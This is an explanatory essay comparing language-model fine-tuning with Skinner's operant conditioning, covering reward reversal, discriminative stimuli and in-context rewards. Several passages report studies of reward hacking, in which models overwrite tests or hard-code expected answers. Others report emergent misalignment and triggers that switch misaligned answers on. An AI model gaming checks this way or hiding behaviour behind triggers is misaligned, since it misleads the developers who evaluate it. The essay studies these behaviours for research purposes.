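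### Rewards that are reversed

A random reward removes the contingency, while an omission procedure reverses it, as in the experiment where each peck prevented the pigeon from getting its grain. In the two-answer example, reversing the checker changes the expected gradient to −p(1 − p), and a step of size 1 lowers p from 0.25 to about 0.217. The ideal test would train two copies of a model, one with the normal checker and one with the reversed checker, and track each copy's probability of answering 42 after that prompt.

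The nearest experiment is by Rad and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs with GRPO and deliberately corrupted the rewards. Accuracy rose when J was positive, meaning that correct programs still earned more on average than incorrect ones. It fell when J was negative, which they call anti-learning. Fully reversing the rewards gives a J of −1. They measured accuracy on validation problems outside the training set, so the results show that the reversal affected programming in general, but not how it changed a particular response to a particular prompt. Gupta and Joshi also describe training with negated *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a grading model uses to score completions. Scores fell from 23.4 to 2.9.

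Faulty checkers are further evidence that a model's behavior follows whatever the reward depends on. Gupta and Joshi summarize arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the checker accepted the word only half the time, the models did not learn to exploit it. Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for using the same word, and within 20 steps it appeared in over 99% of the model's answers. A developer can use reward to strengthen almost any response that the model sometimes makes, which would be hard to do with a reflex.

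Two results seem to contradict this at first. Shao and colleagues also trained a model on problems where its most common answer was wrong, and rewarded only that answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 24.1 points. Gupta and Joshi cite similar training in which every reference answer came from the model's own mistakes. Accuracy across five mathematics tests ended only 9.8 points lower than with correct reference answers.

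Neither of these is a true reversal. An omission checker rewards every answer except the correct one, whereas these checkers reward one wrong answer. If that answer doesn't come up in a group, all completions score 0 and the update is zero. If it does, the correct answer loses probability along with every other unrewarded answer. Shao and colleagues add that many of the rewarded answers were close to the correct ones, so rewarding them also strengthened mostly sound reasoning. An omission test measures what happens to the correct answers on the training prompts, and accuracy on new problems doesn't show this.

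In an experiment also covered in the survey, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on some prompts. With 40% of the questions flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still climbed from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when none were flipped. At 50% it learned nothing. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. If each prompt had its own weights, the model would have learned to answer the flipped questions wrongly and the rest correctly. Because all prompts share the same weights, the majority of the training questions can determine how the model answers new ones.

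### Completions that the model did not produce

Supervised fine-tuning doesn't need the model's answers to vary. If a developer supplies the text "17 + 25 = 42", the gradient on z in the two-answer example is 1 − p, which is largest when the model never gives the correct answer. At p = 0.25, a step of size 1 raises p to about 0.41. The policy gradient for a single correct answer is the supervised gradient multiplied by p, the chance that the model produces the answer itself, because the answer can be rewarded only when the model produces it. At p = 0.01, the supervised gradient is 0.99, a hundred times the policy gradient of 0.0099.

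Konorski and Miller described something similar in a dog. The experimenter lifts the dog's paw, places it against a lever and feeds the dog, which eventually makes the movement without help. They called this "putting through". Skinner replied that bending the dog's leg creates tension and any movement that relieves the tension is reinforced, so the dog emits and learns the response in small steps before food takes over as the reinforcer.

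Skinner's reply works less well for supervised fine-tuning, because the software doesn't sample completions from the model, so nothing corresponds to the dog's small movements. The model learns the answer anyway, so supervised fine-tuning is closer to "putting through" as Konorski and Miller understood it than to operant conditioning.

Preference training on stored completions falls between the two. Direct preference optimization takes a pair of completions that someone has already ranked and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. In the two-answer example, the first gradient on z is β/2 whatever p is, where β is a constant that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The contrast comes from the stored pair, so the model doesn't need to produce either answer during training. If an earlier version of the model wrote both completions, the method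 at least acts on responses the model once made. If people or another model wrote them, it is a comparative form of putting through.

Some reward-based methods mix sampled and stored completions. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (2025) describes one that keeps sampling until it finds a correct answer. If every attempt fails, it replaces one of them with a past correct answer to the same prompt, when one is available. This gives the group the contrast it lacked. An experimenter can't bring back a rat's press from last week and reinforce it today.

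Mao and colleagues tested how much it matters which model produced the completions. They used two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of pre-training and one from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected text. They had each checkpoint generate a set of completions, then trained both checkpoints on each set with the same random rewards, with 16 runs for each combination of checkpoint and set.

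| Source of the completions | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | End of pre-training | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pre-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Early mid-training | End of pre-training | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

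On average, both checkpoints gained more from the later checkpoint's completions than from the earlier one's, so training on a model's own output had no general advantage. The setting was unusual because the rewards were random and the completions stayed the same for all 500 updates. By the end, even a checkpoint's own completions came from an outdated version of it, so the experiment can't show how much continual sampling from the current model contributes when the rewards are informative.

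Supplied completions can also change which responses a later reward acts on. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models first learned from written examples, 1.2% of which included tampering with the tests used to grade them. Two of the six models began to tamper within 100 steps of reward training, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models without those examples also learned to tamper, but their real performance only levelled off. The experiment illustrates how a response can enter a model's repertoire by imitation and then become more frequent through reward, though it included too few models to show that the examples made tampering more likely.

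## Whether prompts gain control through differential reward

A language model gives different completions after different prompts, so prompts have some control over what it produces. Skinner's term "discriminative stimulus" applies to a prompt only if the prompt makes a completion more probable because that completion has earned more reward after that prompt than after others.

### The three clauses applied to a prompt

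Michael's first clause requires the reinforcement to be effective at the time, as grain is for a hungry pigeon. Fine-tuning meets this requirement trivially, if at all, because the update follows the same rule at every step and the trainer never has to deprive the model of anything.

The second clause requires the stimulus to make a type of response more frequent, which anyone can check by sampling. If a model answers "42" in 95 of 100 samples after "17 + 25 =" and in 1 of 100 after "17 + 26 =", the first prompt makes "42" more frequent.

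The third clause is harder to meet because it requires a history of differential reinforcement to have caused that difference. A language model produces nothing without a prompt, so any response it gives in the absence of one prompt is a response to another. A set of sums can provide differential reinforcement across prompts, since the checker returns 1 for "42" after "17 + 25 =" and 0 for "42" after "17 + 26 =". But a good base model already answers the two sums differently before it receives any reward, so the history of differential reward did not cause the difference.

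A large difference in responding doesn't show that differential reward produced it. Researchers sometimes measure discrimination by dividing the responses made during the discriminative stimulus by the total made during that stimulus and S-delta, so that 0.5 means no discrimination. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* reports mean values of 0.985 and 0.998 for pigeons whose pecks at a stimulus were untrained and had no effect on what happened next. The equivalent figure for the two sums is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.01), or about 0.99, and a base model might score just as high before any reward-based fine-tuning.

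### The complaint about instructions in teaching

Behavior analysts have criticized one another for overlooking the third clause. In *On the use of the term, "discriminative stimulus," in behavior analytic practice*, Axe and McCarthy‐Pepin (2021) complain that colleagues often equate the term with an instruction in discrete-trial teaching. They blame the definition's complexity and errors in teaching manuals.

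Suppose a teacher puts a red card and a blue card on a table, says "touch red", and praises the child for touching the red one. If every trial begins with that instruction, touching the red card always earns praise, and the child may learn to touch it whatever the teacher says. To make praise depend on the instruction, the teacher has to mix in trials that begin with "touch blue", on which touching the red card earns nothing.

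A prompt may not gain control over an answer just because the answer is rewarded after it. A model rewarded only for answering 42 to "17 + 25 =" may become more likely to answer 42 after any sum. Real training sets are varied, so the same answer earns reward after one prompt and not after another. This gives control to the parts of a prompt that vary with the correct answer. It doesn't give control to a fixed instruction that appears in every training prompt, because the model is never trained without it. Nor does it tie a habit such as checking arithmetic to particular prompts, if the habit improves the score after every prompt in the set.

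*A Commentary on Development, SDs, and EOs* questions whether instructions are discriminative stimuli in ordinary family life. When a parent says "Sit down" and the child sits, praise follows only in textbooks and discrete-trial training. The commentary treats sitting as avoidance. Frowns and scoldings have accompanied standing after being told to sit, so that situation has become unpleasant. If that is right, the instruction works more like the shock in Michael's example than like the tone that signals when relief is available. A model's bad completion gets a below-average score, but only after the completion has ended, so nothing unpleasant is present while the model responds.

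### Two prompts that share a weight

A toy model like the earlier one, with shared and prompt-specific weights, can show how reward gives a prompt control. This time there are two prompts, X and Y, and two answers, A and B. The log-odds of A, meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by that of B, are

s + d_X after X, and s + d_Y after Y

The weight s applies after both prompts, while d_X and d_Y each apply after only one. All three start at zero, so A has a probability of 50% after either prompt. In the first step, the prompt is X, and the checker returns 1 for A and 0 for B. The expected gradient on the log-odds is p(1 − p), or 0.25, so a step of size 1 adds 0.25 to both s and d_X. In the second step, the prompt is Y, and the checker rewards B instead. The table gives the results, along with the discrimination index used for the pigeons.

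| Training so far | s | d_X | d_Y | A after X | A after Y | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| One step on X, rewarding A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 62% | 56% | 0.53 |
| One further step on Y, rewarding B | 0.00 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 56% | 44% | 0.56 |
| Ten rounds of both steps | −0.05 | 1.93 | −1.97 | 87% | 12% | 0.88 |

The first step also makes A more probable after Y, although A has not been rewarded there. Skinner called this generalization induction. The second step lowers the probability of A after Y, and the decrease spreads back to X. As in Skinner's account, each spread effect is weaker than the direct one. Each step changes two weights that affect A after the trained prompt, but only one of them, s, affects A after the other prompt, so the spread is exactly half as large in log-odds. With more rounds, the changes to s nearly cancel, while d_X and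 d_Y move apart.

The discrimination requires both d_X and d_Y, but neither has any meaning before training. The model comes to favor A after prompt X only because A was rewarded more after X than after Y. At least in this example, a prompt satisfies Michael's third clause.

In a real network, the overlap between prompts depends on all the weights. A small step of size α on completion y of prompt x changes the log-probability of completion y′ of another prompt x′ by approximately

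Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ α A ∇log π(y | x) · ∇log π(y′ | x′)

Here A is the advantage, and the dot product measures how far the two gradients point in the same direction. If they are at right angles, the reward has no immediate effect on the second completion's probability. If they point in opposite directions, rewarding one completion makes the other less probable.

Behavior analysts use a *generalization gradient* to measure how far conditioning spreads to similar stimuli. They might train a pigeon to peck at a green light, then present lights of other colors and plot how pecking declines as the colors become less like green. A researcher could likewise reward a completion after one prompt and measure its probability after increasingly altered versions of that prompt. But Pavlovian responses show such gradients too, so the researcher couldn't tell from the shape of the curve whether the prompt's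 control is operant.

### Rewards that affect other prompts

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured this spread between two programming tasks. In the first, a model had to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It wrote its solution in one file, but it could also change a second file containing the test. The reward depended mainly on whether the test passed, so the model could get it by making the test accept anything. Researchers call getting the reward without doing the task *reward hacking*.

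Khalifa and colleagues then gave the trained models HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Another model judged whether each solution that passed the visible tests was a hack. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of hacks rose from 3% before training to 38% after both supervised examples and reward training. For Qwen3-8B, the share was still 3% after the supervised examples and rose to 17% only after reward training, so the rise in that model can be attributed to the reward stage. Penalizing detected hacks during training reduced the share for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 38% to 15%.

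The form of the response changed as well. During training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had mostly learned to overwrite the test, but its hacks on HumanEval typically wrote the expected answers to the visible tests into the program. These two hacks have little in common except that they obtain a passing result, whereas a peck at a green light and a peck at a blue one are much the same movement. A behavior analyst could place both hacks in one operant, because operants are classes defined by their effects, but the class would then have to be broad enough to include a response that training had not rewarded.

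### Prompts after which nothing earns a reward

Skinner's rats came to press less in the dark even though he rewarded no other behavior there. In the two-prompt example, however, the second step rewarded B. If the checker instead returns 0 for both answers after Y, the expected gradient is zero, and A stays at 56% after Y no matter how often the software presents that prompt. The increase that spread from X remains, so an S-delta in Skinner's original sense produces no discrimination.

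Training on other prompts can still reduce A after Y if it rewards B and changes the shared weight. So can the penalty for moving away from the reference model, which pulls each answer back towards its probability in that model. If the reference probability is 50% and the penalty has a weight β of 0.1, one step on Y lowers A from 56.2% to 55.9%. This is like extinction in one way, since lever pressing also returns towards its operant level when food stops. But the penalty also pulls against A after X while A still earns reward there, and it raises the probability of answers that training had made less probable.

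Many developers leave the penalty out. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, omit it because a rule-based checker, unlike a reward model, doesn't become less accurate as the language model changes. Leaving it out also saves memory and computation.

The third way to reduce A is to reward a competing response. Even if B earned only 0.1 after Y and A earned 0, the expected gradient on the log-odds would be −0.1p(1 − p), and A would slowly become less likely.

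A defender of the operant view can reply that an animal's responses also compete with one another, although no named author makes this reply for language models. A rat that stops pressing a lever grooms, sniffs or rests instead, and each of these activities has its own consequences. Extinction might therefore always involve competition from reinforcers that the experimenter didn't arrange.

Researchers can arrange the rival response explicitly. *Extinction of cue-evoked drug-seeking relies on degrading hierarchical instrumental expectancies* describes a procedure in which people pressed one key for beer points and another for chocolate points. On half of the 48 trials, they saw two jugs of beer knocked together. For half of the participants, the beer key earned nothing on those trials, while the chocolate key still earned points. On the other trials, both keys earned points as before. This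 procedure has the same form as the step on Y that rewards B.

The reply narrows the difference between rats and models without removing it. A rat usually gets something from alternative behaviors even if the experimenter arranges no reward for them. The same checker scores all of a model's completions, so if it returns 0 for every one, no alternative has an advantage. Developers who want a model to stop attempting impossible problems therefore need to reward a specific alternative, such as saying that it can't solve them.

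### Templates that work before any reward

Michael's third clause excludes control that a prompt had before reward training. Liu and colleagues measured how strong this earlier control can be by varying the *template*, the fixed text that software wraps around every question. One template, from the developers of DeepSeek-R1, introduces a conversation in which an assistant reasons between special tags and then answers. Another, for Qwen's mathematics models, asks for step-by-step reasoning. In a third condition, the model received only the question.

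The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests before any reward training, with the software always choosing the most probable token.

| Template | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-Math | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| None | 33.1% | 38.2% |

Text that contained no mathematics lowered the larger model's score from nearly 40% to zero. Reward for using one template and not another can't explain this drop. Liu and colleagues suspect that the Qwen models were pre-trained on questions followed directly by answers, which would make a bare question the most familiar prompt. The R1 template helped the Llama and DeepSeek base models because without it they more often continued the question instead of answering it.

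Liu and colleagues then trained the smaller model separately with each template, using a variant of GRPO. With a suitable set of questions, all three versions reached about 40%. Training with the R1 template raised the score by 32 points, but the model had already scored 33% without a template, so most of that gain restored an ability that the template had suppressed. Liu and colleagues conclude the same and advise caution about large gains from reinforcement learning.

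This training reduced the differences between templates, whereas discrimination training should increase them. This is not evidence against the operant account, because each run used a single template throughout, so the reward never depended on which template was present. The template was like the instruction "touch red" given on every trial. To test whether the template had gained control anyway, a researcher would have to remove it from a trained model and measure how much of the improvement remained.

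Rewarding answers to particular questions also affects answers to many others. With the Qwen-Math template, the best final result came from training on about 8,000 grade-school problems, which nearly doubled accuracy on the much harder tests. A narrow set worked less well with the R1 template. Liu and colleagues infer that when the template already suits the model, the reward mainly strengthens sound reasoning the model can already produce.

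### Training prompts that request the behavior

Developers can use a prompt's existing control over a model to limit what the model learns in training. In *inoculation prompting*, they add an instruction that asks for an unwanted behavior, train the model on text that contains the behavior, and then remove the instruction. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer school mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though often still in capitals. When the instruction mentioned capitals instead, the model later answered in Spanish with ordinary capitalization.

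Another training mixture had half its answers in Spanish and half in French. When no instruction was added during training, the model later used Spanish about 60% of the time. When the Spanish instruction was added to only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French after training.

Tan and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, so none of these results involved reward. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish text less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model's behavior in general. The two-prompt example gives the same result. Suppose X already contains an instruction that makes A 95% probable, while A is 50% probable after Y. A supervised step of size 1 on A after X adds only 0.05 to the shared weight, which raises the probability of A after Y to 51%. Without the instruction, the step would add 0.5 and raise it to 62%. If training instead used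 the expected policy gradient and rewarded A, the probability after Y would rise to 51% with the instruction and 56% without it. Under both methods, training on X affects behavior after Y less when X already controls the response.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found some support for this explanation. They measured how strongly various instructions produced an unwanted behavior before training, then used the same instructions during supervised training. In four cases, the correlation between an instruction's initial effect and its success as an inoculation was between 0.57 and 0.90. In a fifth case, none of the instructions initially made the Qwen 2 base model hack programming tests, yet inoculation still worked. Small changes in wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence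 beginning with "Respond".

Tan and colleagues' tests with a meaningless trigger come closer to discrimination training. Models fine-tuned on insecure code sometimes give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. When all the insecure code came with the trigger, the harmful answers weren't limited to prompts that contained it. In another experiment, 6,000 examples of insecure code included a trigger and 6,000 examples of secure code didn't. That model gave misaligned answers when the trigger was present and aligned ones otherwise. A neutral cue thus gained control when the training set contrasted examples with and without it. The two experiments also differ in other ways, and the contrast was between supplied texts, not rewards.

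### Inoculation during reward training

Changing the prompt during reward training can change what else a model learns while it earns the same reward. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used GRPO to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, and told the model about ways to cheat. They made five runs for each condition. Models that learned to hack did so on almost every problem by the end of training, and they also did worse on other evaluations, such as one that gives the model a chance to frame a colleague. In another condition, the prompt said that passing the tests was the only goal and that hacking was acceptable. These models also hacked, but their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

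Jose and Stastny designed this part to replicate a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which had found the same benefit from changing the training prompt. They also report that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute failed to replicate the result, measuring no benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested.

If the positive result is sound, we can't predict how the model will behave elsewhere by counting rewarded hacks. A behavior analyst might say that the two prompts put the same program into different classes of response, so that submitting a hack is grouped with following instructions when the added instruction is present and with deceiving the user when it is absent. But reward history didn't create those classes, because the difference was present from the first rewarded completion.

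A further experiment supports the importance of earlier text. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. The model's statements about hacking became more favorable, but after reward training its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in runs without the documents. Another set of about 19,000 documents linked reward hackers with consequentialist ethics, the view that outcomes decide what is right. Reward training made the moral reasoning of a model trained on these documents more consequentialist, but had no such effect on a model that had not been trained on them. Jose and Stastny propose that documents can add a new association more easily than override an old one. This remains a hypothesis because they used one model and one training task.

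Khalifa and colleagues measured the rewarded response itself. They told a model to exploit the test during reward training and removed the instruction afterwards, which nearly eliminated hacking. The instruction therefore strongly controlled a response that had earned reward in its presence. But it also described that response in plain English and appeared in every reward-training prompt, so the experiment can't separate control by the instruction's meaning from control by its reward history.

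### Similar wording and novel instructions

Training prompts can retain control over a model's behavior in ways that ordinary tests miss. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do when bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about a fishing trip. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was ordinary helpful conversation. Under 0.4% of answers were misaligned with no system prompt, but 22.3% were when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the code in training.

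These were again supervised examples, so they show generalization and discrimination without reward. They also bear on whether a model responds to an instruction's meaning. A person who obeys an instruction shouldn't do the same thing when told the opposite, whereas a pigeon may well peck at a light that resembles the one used in training. Dubiński and colleagues found that after inoculation, prompts similar in form to the training instruction could bring back the unwanted behavior even if they meant the opposite. For this reason, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculation phrase as a learned trigger.

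Yet much of what prompts do looks like instruction. A model asked for a limerick about a heron that repairs bicycles will probably write one the first time, although no completion of that prompt has ever earned a reward. By Michael's definition, a prompt with no reward history can't itself be a discriminative stimulus. An advocate of the operant view could reply that the new prompt resembles others after which limericks earned reward, or that reward strengthened instruction-following as a general class of behavior. Either could be true, but supervised fine-tuning also teaches models to follow instructions, so success with a new prompt doesn't show that reward was responsible.

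Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt tested what happens when a statement in the prompt conflicts with later results. GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly chose whether to play rock-paper-scissors against Sam or Alex. For the first 40 trials, playing the better opponent, such as Sam, gave a 70% chance of winning, a 15% chance of a tie and a 15% chance of losing. For the next 40 trials, the odds were reversed, so Alex became the better choice. Only some prompts included a rule such as "Sam is not very good at this game". The researchers ran each version with and without extended reasoning.

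All four models showed some insensitivity to the reversal when the prompt contained the rule. According to Ruiz and Cardona-Betancourt's summary, GPT 5.2 and Grok 4.1 were almost completely rigid, whereas Claude Opus 4.5 remained flexible. Extended reasoning had limited effects. The rule influenced choices without earlier training on Sam and Alex, and in the most rigid models it outweighed dozens of later results. This fits the view of prompts as instructions, but it doesn't show where the models' tendency to rely on such statements came from, because their earlier training probably rewarded attention to what users write.

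### Training a neutral cue and reversing it

A cue whose meaning is unrelated to the rewarded behavior would distinguish control by reward from control by instruction. *Stimulus Control*, a page on animal training, notes that trainers who reinforced a chicken for pecking a circle could have made a square the discriminative stimulus by using it instead. Reward should likewise be able to make arbitrary text in a prompt a discriminative stimulus.

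Suppose a model has to choose one of two listed words, such as "river, stone", and the software puts either "[kel]" or "[dov]" before each pair. The researcher first samples the model to confirm that the two strings affect its choice equally, then runs reward training with both strings mixed in every batch. The checker rewards one copy of the model for choosing the first word when the string is "[kel]" and the second word when it is "[dov]". A second copy gets the opposite assignment, and a third earns reward for choosing the first word with either string. The researcher then tests all three copies on new pairs.

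If differential reward gives prompts control, the first two copies should develop opposite preferences after the same string, and the third should choose the first word whichever string it is given. When the checker then reverses the assignments in the first two copies, their preferences should reverse too. This result would be hard to explain by the strings' meaning, which doesn't change between copies or after the reversal.

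Reversal may take longer than the original training. In the two-prompt example, ten rounds put A at 87% after X and 12% after Y. After ten more rounds with the rewards reversed, A is at 31% after X and 15% after Y. A doesn't become more probable after Y than after X until the fourteenth round of reversal. The change is slow because expected updates are small when an answer is nearly certain or nearly absent. An experimenter who stopped after ten rounds of reversal might wrongly conclude that the cue's effect couldn't be reversed.

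*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes two deliberately small experiments on a related question, whether labels about evaluation can steer a model's behavior. But these labels have meaning, so their effect might come partly from what the model had already learned about the words.

For ordinary prompts, the researcher has to compare control before and after reward training. If the discrimination index for answering 42 to "17 + 25 =" and not to "17 + 26 =" is 0.98 in the base model and 0.99 after training, reward can have contributed very little of that control. If the index for choosing the first word after "[kel]" and "[dov]" rises from 0.50 to 0.88, but stays at 0.50 in the copy whose reward ignores the strings, differential reward accounts for the whole increase.

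## Whether reward is a consequence for the model

Differential reward can give a prompt control over a completion even though the model never receives the reward. In the two-prompt example, training uses the checker's score of 1 or 0 to change the weights, but the score never appears in the text that the model reads. A pigeon, by contrast, sees and eats its grain. Skinner's third term is a consequence, so the operant account has to explain how a score can be a consequence for a model that doesn't receive it.

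### A number outside the model's input

In *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, Sam Ringer (2022) argues that reward in reinforcement learning selects behavior and doesn't work as an incentive. He contrasts this with the usual explanation of dog training, in which a dog likes biscuits, gets one for sitting, and learns that it can get more by sitting when told. If a model in training were conscious, he argues, it would wake up without memories, act, lose consciousness and wake up again slightly altered, without ever seeing a reward. He compares this to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the others, without giving any of them a biscuit.

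Ringer presents his post as a restatement of part of Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner mainly asks whether a trained agent will pursue reward for its own sake. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward. In one of his examples, a person trains an agent by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the agent's computations at that moment, which are about trash. Even if the agent later works out what the button does, it has no history of acting to get the button pressed. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater".

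Neither writer discusses Skinner, but Turner's vocabulary is close to Skinner's. He calls reward a "reinforcer" and says it imposes a "reinforcement schedule". He corrected his essay in November 2022, because policy-gradient methods don't in general reinforce whatever computations came before the reward. The revised essay describes reward as making certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations, which is nearly the three-term contingency.

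Their description is an objection to the operant account only if a reinforcer must be a stimulus that acts on the learner. A food pellet is such a stimulus, but the score in ordinary fine-tuning is not, because it only scales a weight update after the completion has ended.

Ringer's experimental example doesn't support the objection. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still went right. This is easier to explain if reward selected whatever behavior had reached the coin than if it made the agent want coins, since always going right had worked as well as going to the coin. But a behavior analyst would expect the same result, because the agent, like the child who only ever heard "touch red", had never faced a case in which its simpler habit failed.

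### Past consequences and future goals

Skinner rejected the usual explanation of dog training too. In a 1953 passage that appears in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 5* (2016), he writes that people behave "because of the consequences which have followed similar behavior in the past", not because of consequences still to come.

*Selection by Consequences* (Skinner, 1981) extends this into a general theory with three levels: natural selection acts on species, operant conditioning on the behavior of individuals, and a third process on cultures. At every level, "only past consequences figure in selection." A species has eyes because earlier members that saw better were more likely to pass on the trait, not so that its members will see better. Likewise, an operant was shaped by past consequences, and its present consequences merely resemble those rather than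 being its purpose.

Skinner also denied that people store information about past contingencies and look it up when they act. He held that contingencies change people, who then behave differently. This describes a weight update well. Deleting every score from the training records after training would not change how often the model answers 42.

On this view, a subject need not represent, expect or want a consequence. Ringer's distinction between selection and incentive is therefore an objection to a popular account of conditioning that Skinner also opposed, and it doesn't distinguish language models from dogs.

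Ringer's hundred dogs are still a better comparison for evolution strategies than for GRPO. Skinner distinguished natural selection from operant conditioning partly by how their results persist. A species passes traits to its offspring, while reinforced behavior stays in the individual's repertoire. The effects of GRPO likewise stay in the model whose outputs were rewarded.

Skinner wrote in his summary that selection by consequences occurs only in living things "or in machines made by living things". He also accepted that a computer could be programmed to model operant conditioning. But a computer that models a process doesn't necessarily undergo it, and Skinner didn't discuss what a machine's reinforcers would be.

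### Whether a reinforcer has to be a stimulus

Skinner's early definitions are less favorable to the operant account. In 1937 he defined conditioning by the presentation of a reinforcing stimulus, and in 1938 he named the reinforcing stimulus as one of his three terms. A reward score that never enters the model's input doesn't fit that wording.

Skinner's later wording is broader. In 1981 he wrote that "events" which immediately follow responses strengthen them, and a passage in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues, Chapter 11* calls "the selecting consequence a reinforcer". Neither phrase mentions a stimulus. But he was writing about animals, whose reinforcers ordinarily act on them as stimuli, so this wording is weak evidence that he would have accepted a consequence the subject never senses.

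Electrical brain stimulation is an intermediate case. It can reinforce a rat's lever pressing although nothing reaches the rat's eyes, ears or mouth, so a reinforcer doesn't have to pass through a sense organ. However, the current sets off activity in the rat's brain, and the rat may feel something, whereas a weight update changes the network without giving it anything to react to.

The source of a reinforcer's effect also differs. Skinner held that operant conditioning evolved together with "a susceptibility to reinforcement by certain kinds of consequences". A duckling, for instance, inherits a tendency to move towards large moving objects, and being near such an object also reinforces its behavior. This susceptibility is part of the duckling, whereas in fine-tuning a score of 1 strengthens a completion because an engineer wrote the update rule that way. If the engineer reversed one sign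 in the code, the same score would weaken the completion.

A defender of the operant account could answer that the learner is the network together with its update rule. That combination receives the score, and it includes the update rule just as a rat includes the mechanism that changes its synapses. No named author makes this argument, but it is reasonable as long as training continues. After training, the developer normally releases the network without the update rule, so the argument has the odd implication that the model people use is only part of the learner. Scores no longer have any lasting effect on that model.

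Reward is therefore a consequence if the term means only an event that depends on a response and changes how often such responses occur later. Reward is not a reinforcing stimulus in Skinner's early sense. Ringer and Turner describe this difference correctly, but it rules out calling reward a consequence only for someone who keeps the early definition.

### Rewards that the model can read

Developers can also put the results of a model's actions into its context, the text it reads before producing the next token. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) classifies feedback by when it takes effect. If someone tells a model that its third step contains an error, the message can improve the current attempt but leaves the weights unchanged. If a developer trains the model on a judgement that one answer is better than another, the training changes the weights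 and affects later conversations.

The same event can be a stimulus for a model and also have a lasting effect on its weights. In an example from Tayal and colleagues, a coding agent writes a patch, runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises its work. Developers later collect successful and failed attempts and use them to fine-tune the model. A failed test is a stimulus when the agent reads the error message, but reading it has no lasting effect on the weights. Fine-tuning on the attempt does have a lasting effect, even if the failure isn't a stimulus for the model during training. A food pellet acts on the rat as a stimulus and also changes its later behavior.

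*TextualRL* (2026) describes a method between these two time scales. The weights stay fixed, but the software uses task rewards to revise the text the agent receives on later tasks. The effect outlasts the episode because the revised text is kept in a document. Skinner objected to saying that people store contingencies, but he thought "storage" might be a legitimate word for cultures, which keep parts of their practices in documents. By that comparison, revising an agent's instructions is more like rewriting a manual than conditioning the person who reads it.

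In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can learn from scores in the context alone. After each attempt, the software added the response and its numerical score, labeled "Reward", to the next prompt. The model received no written criticism. Some prompts told it to try something different from its earlier responses, and others told it to use the highest-scoring ones to produce its best answer. One version alternated between the two instructions, and another let the model choose.

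In one experiment, GPT-4.1 attempted 100 problems from the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Song and colleagues report that responses improved as the context grew and that performance fell when they removed the rewards. They call their evidence a "duck test", meaning that the process looks enough like reinforcement learning to count as it. However, the rewards in this game were scores that the model itself produced, and separate software checked the answers only for the researchers' evaluation. The scores may have helped the model keep track of its own judgements, which is different from learning from consequences that the environment supplies.

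Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* by changing the rewards. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B 50 attempts at programming problems and 10 at tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science. The model saw earlier attempts with true scores, reversed scores, random scores or no scores. In all four conditions it did better than a model that saw no earlier attempts. It did about as well with random scores or no scores as with true ones. Even reversed scores, which labelled the best attempts as the worst, reduced performance only slightly on the programming problems.

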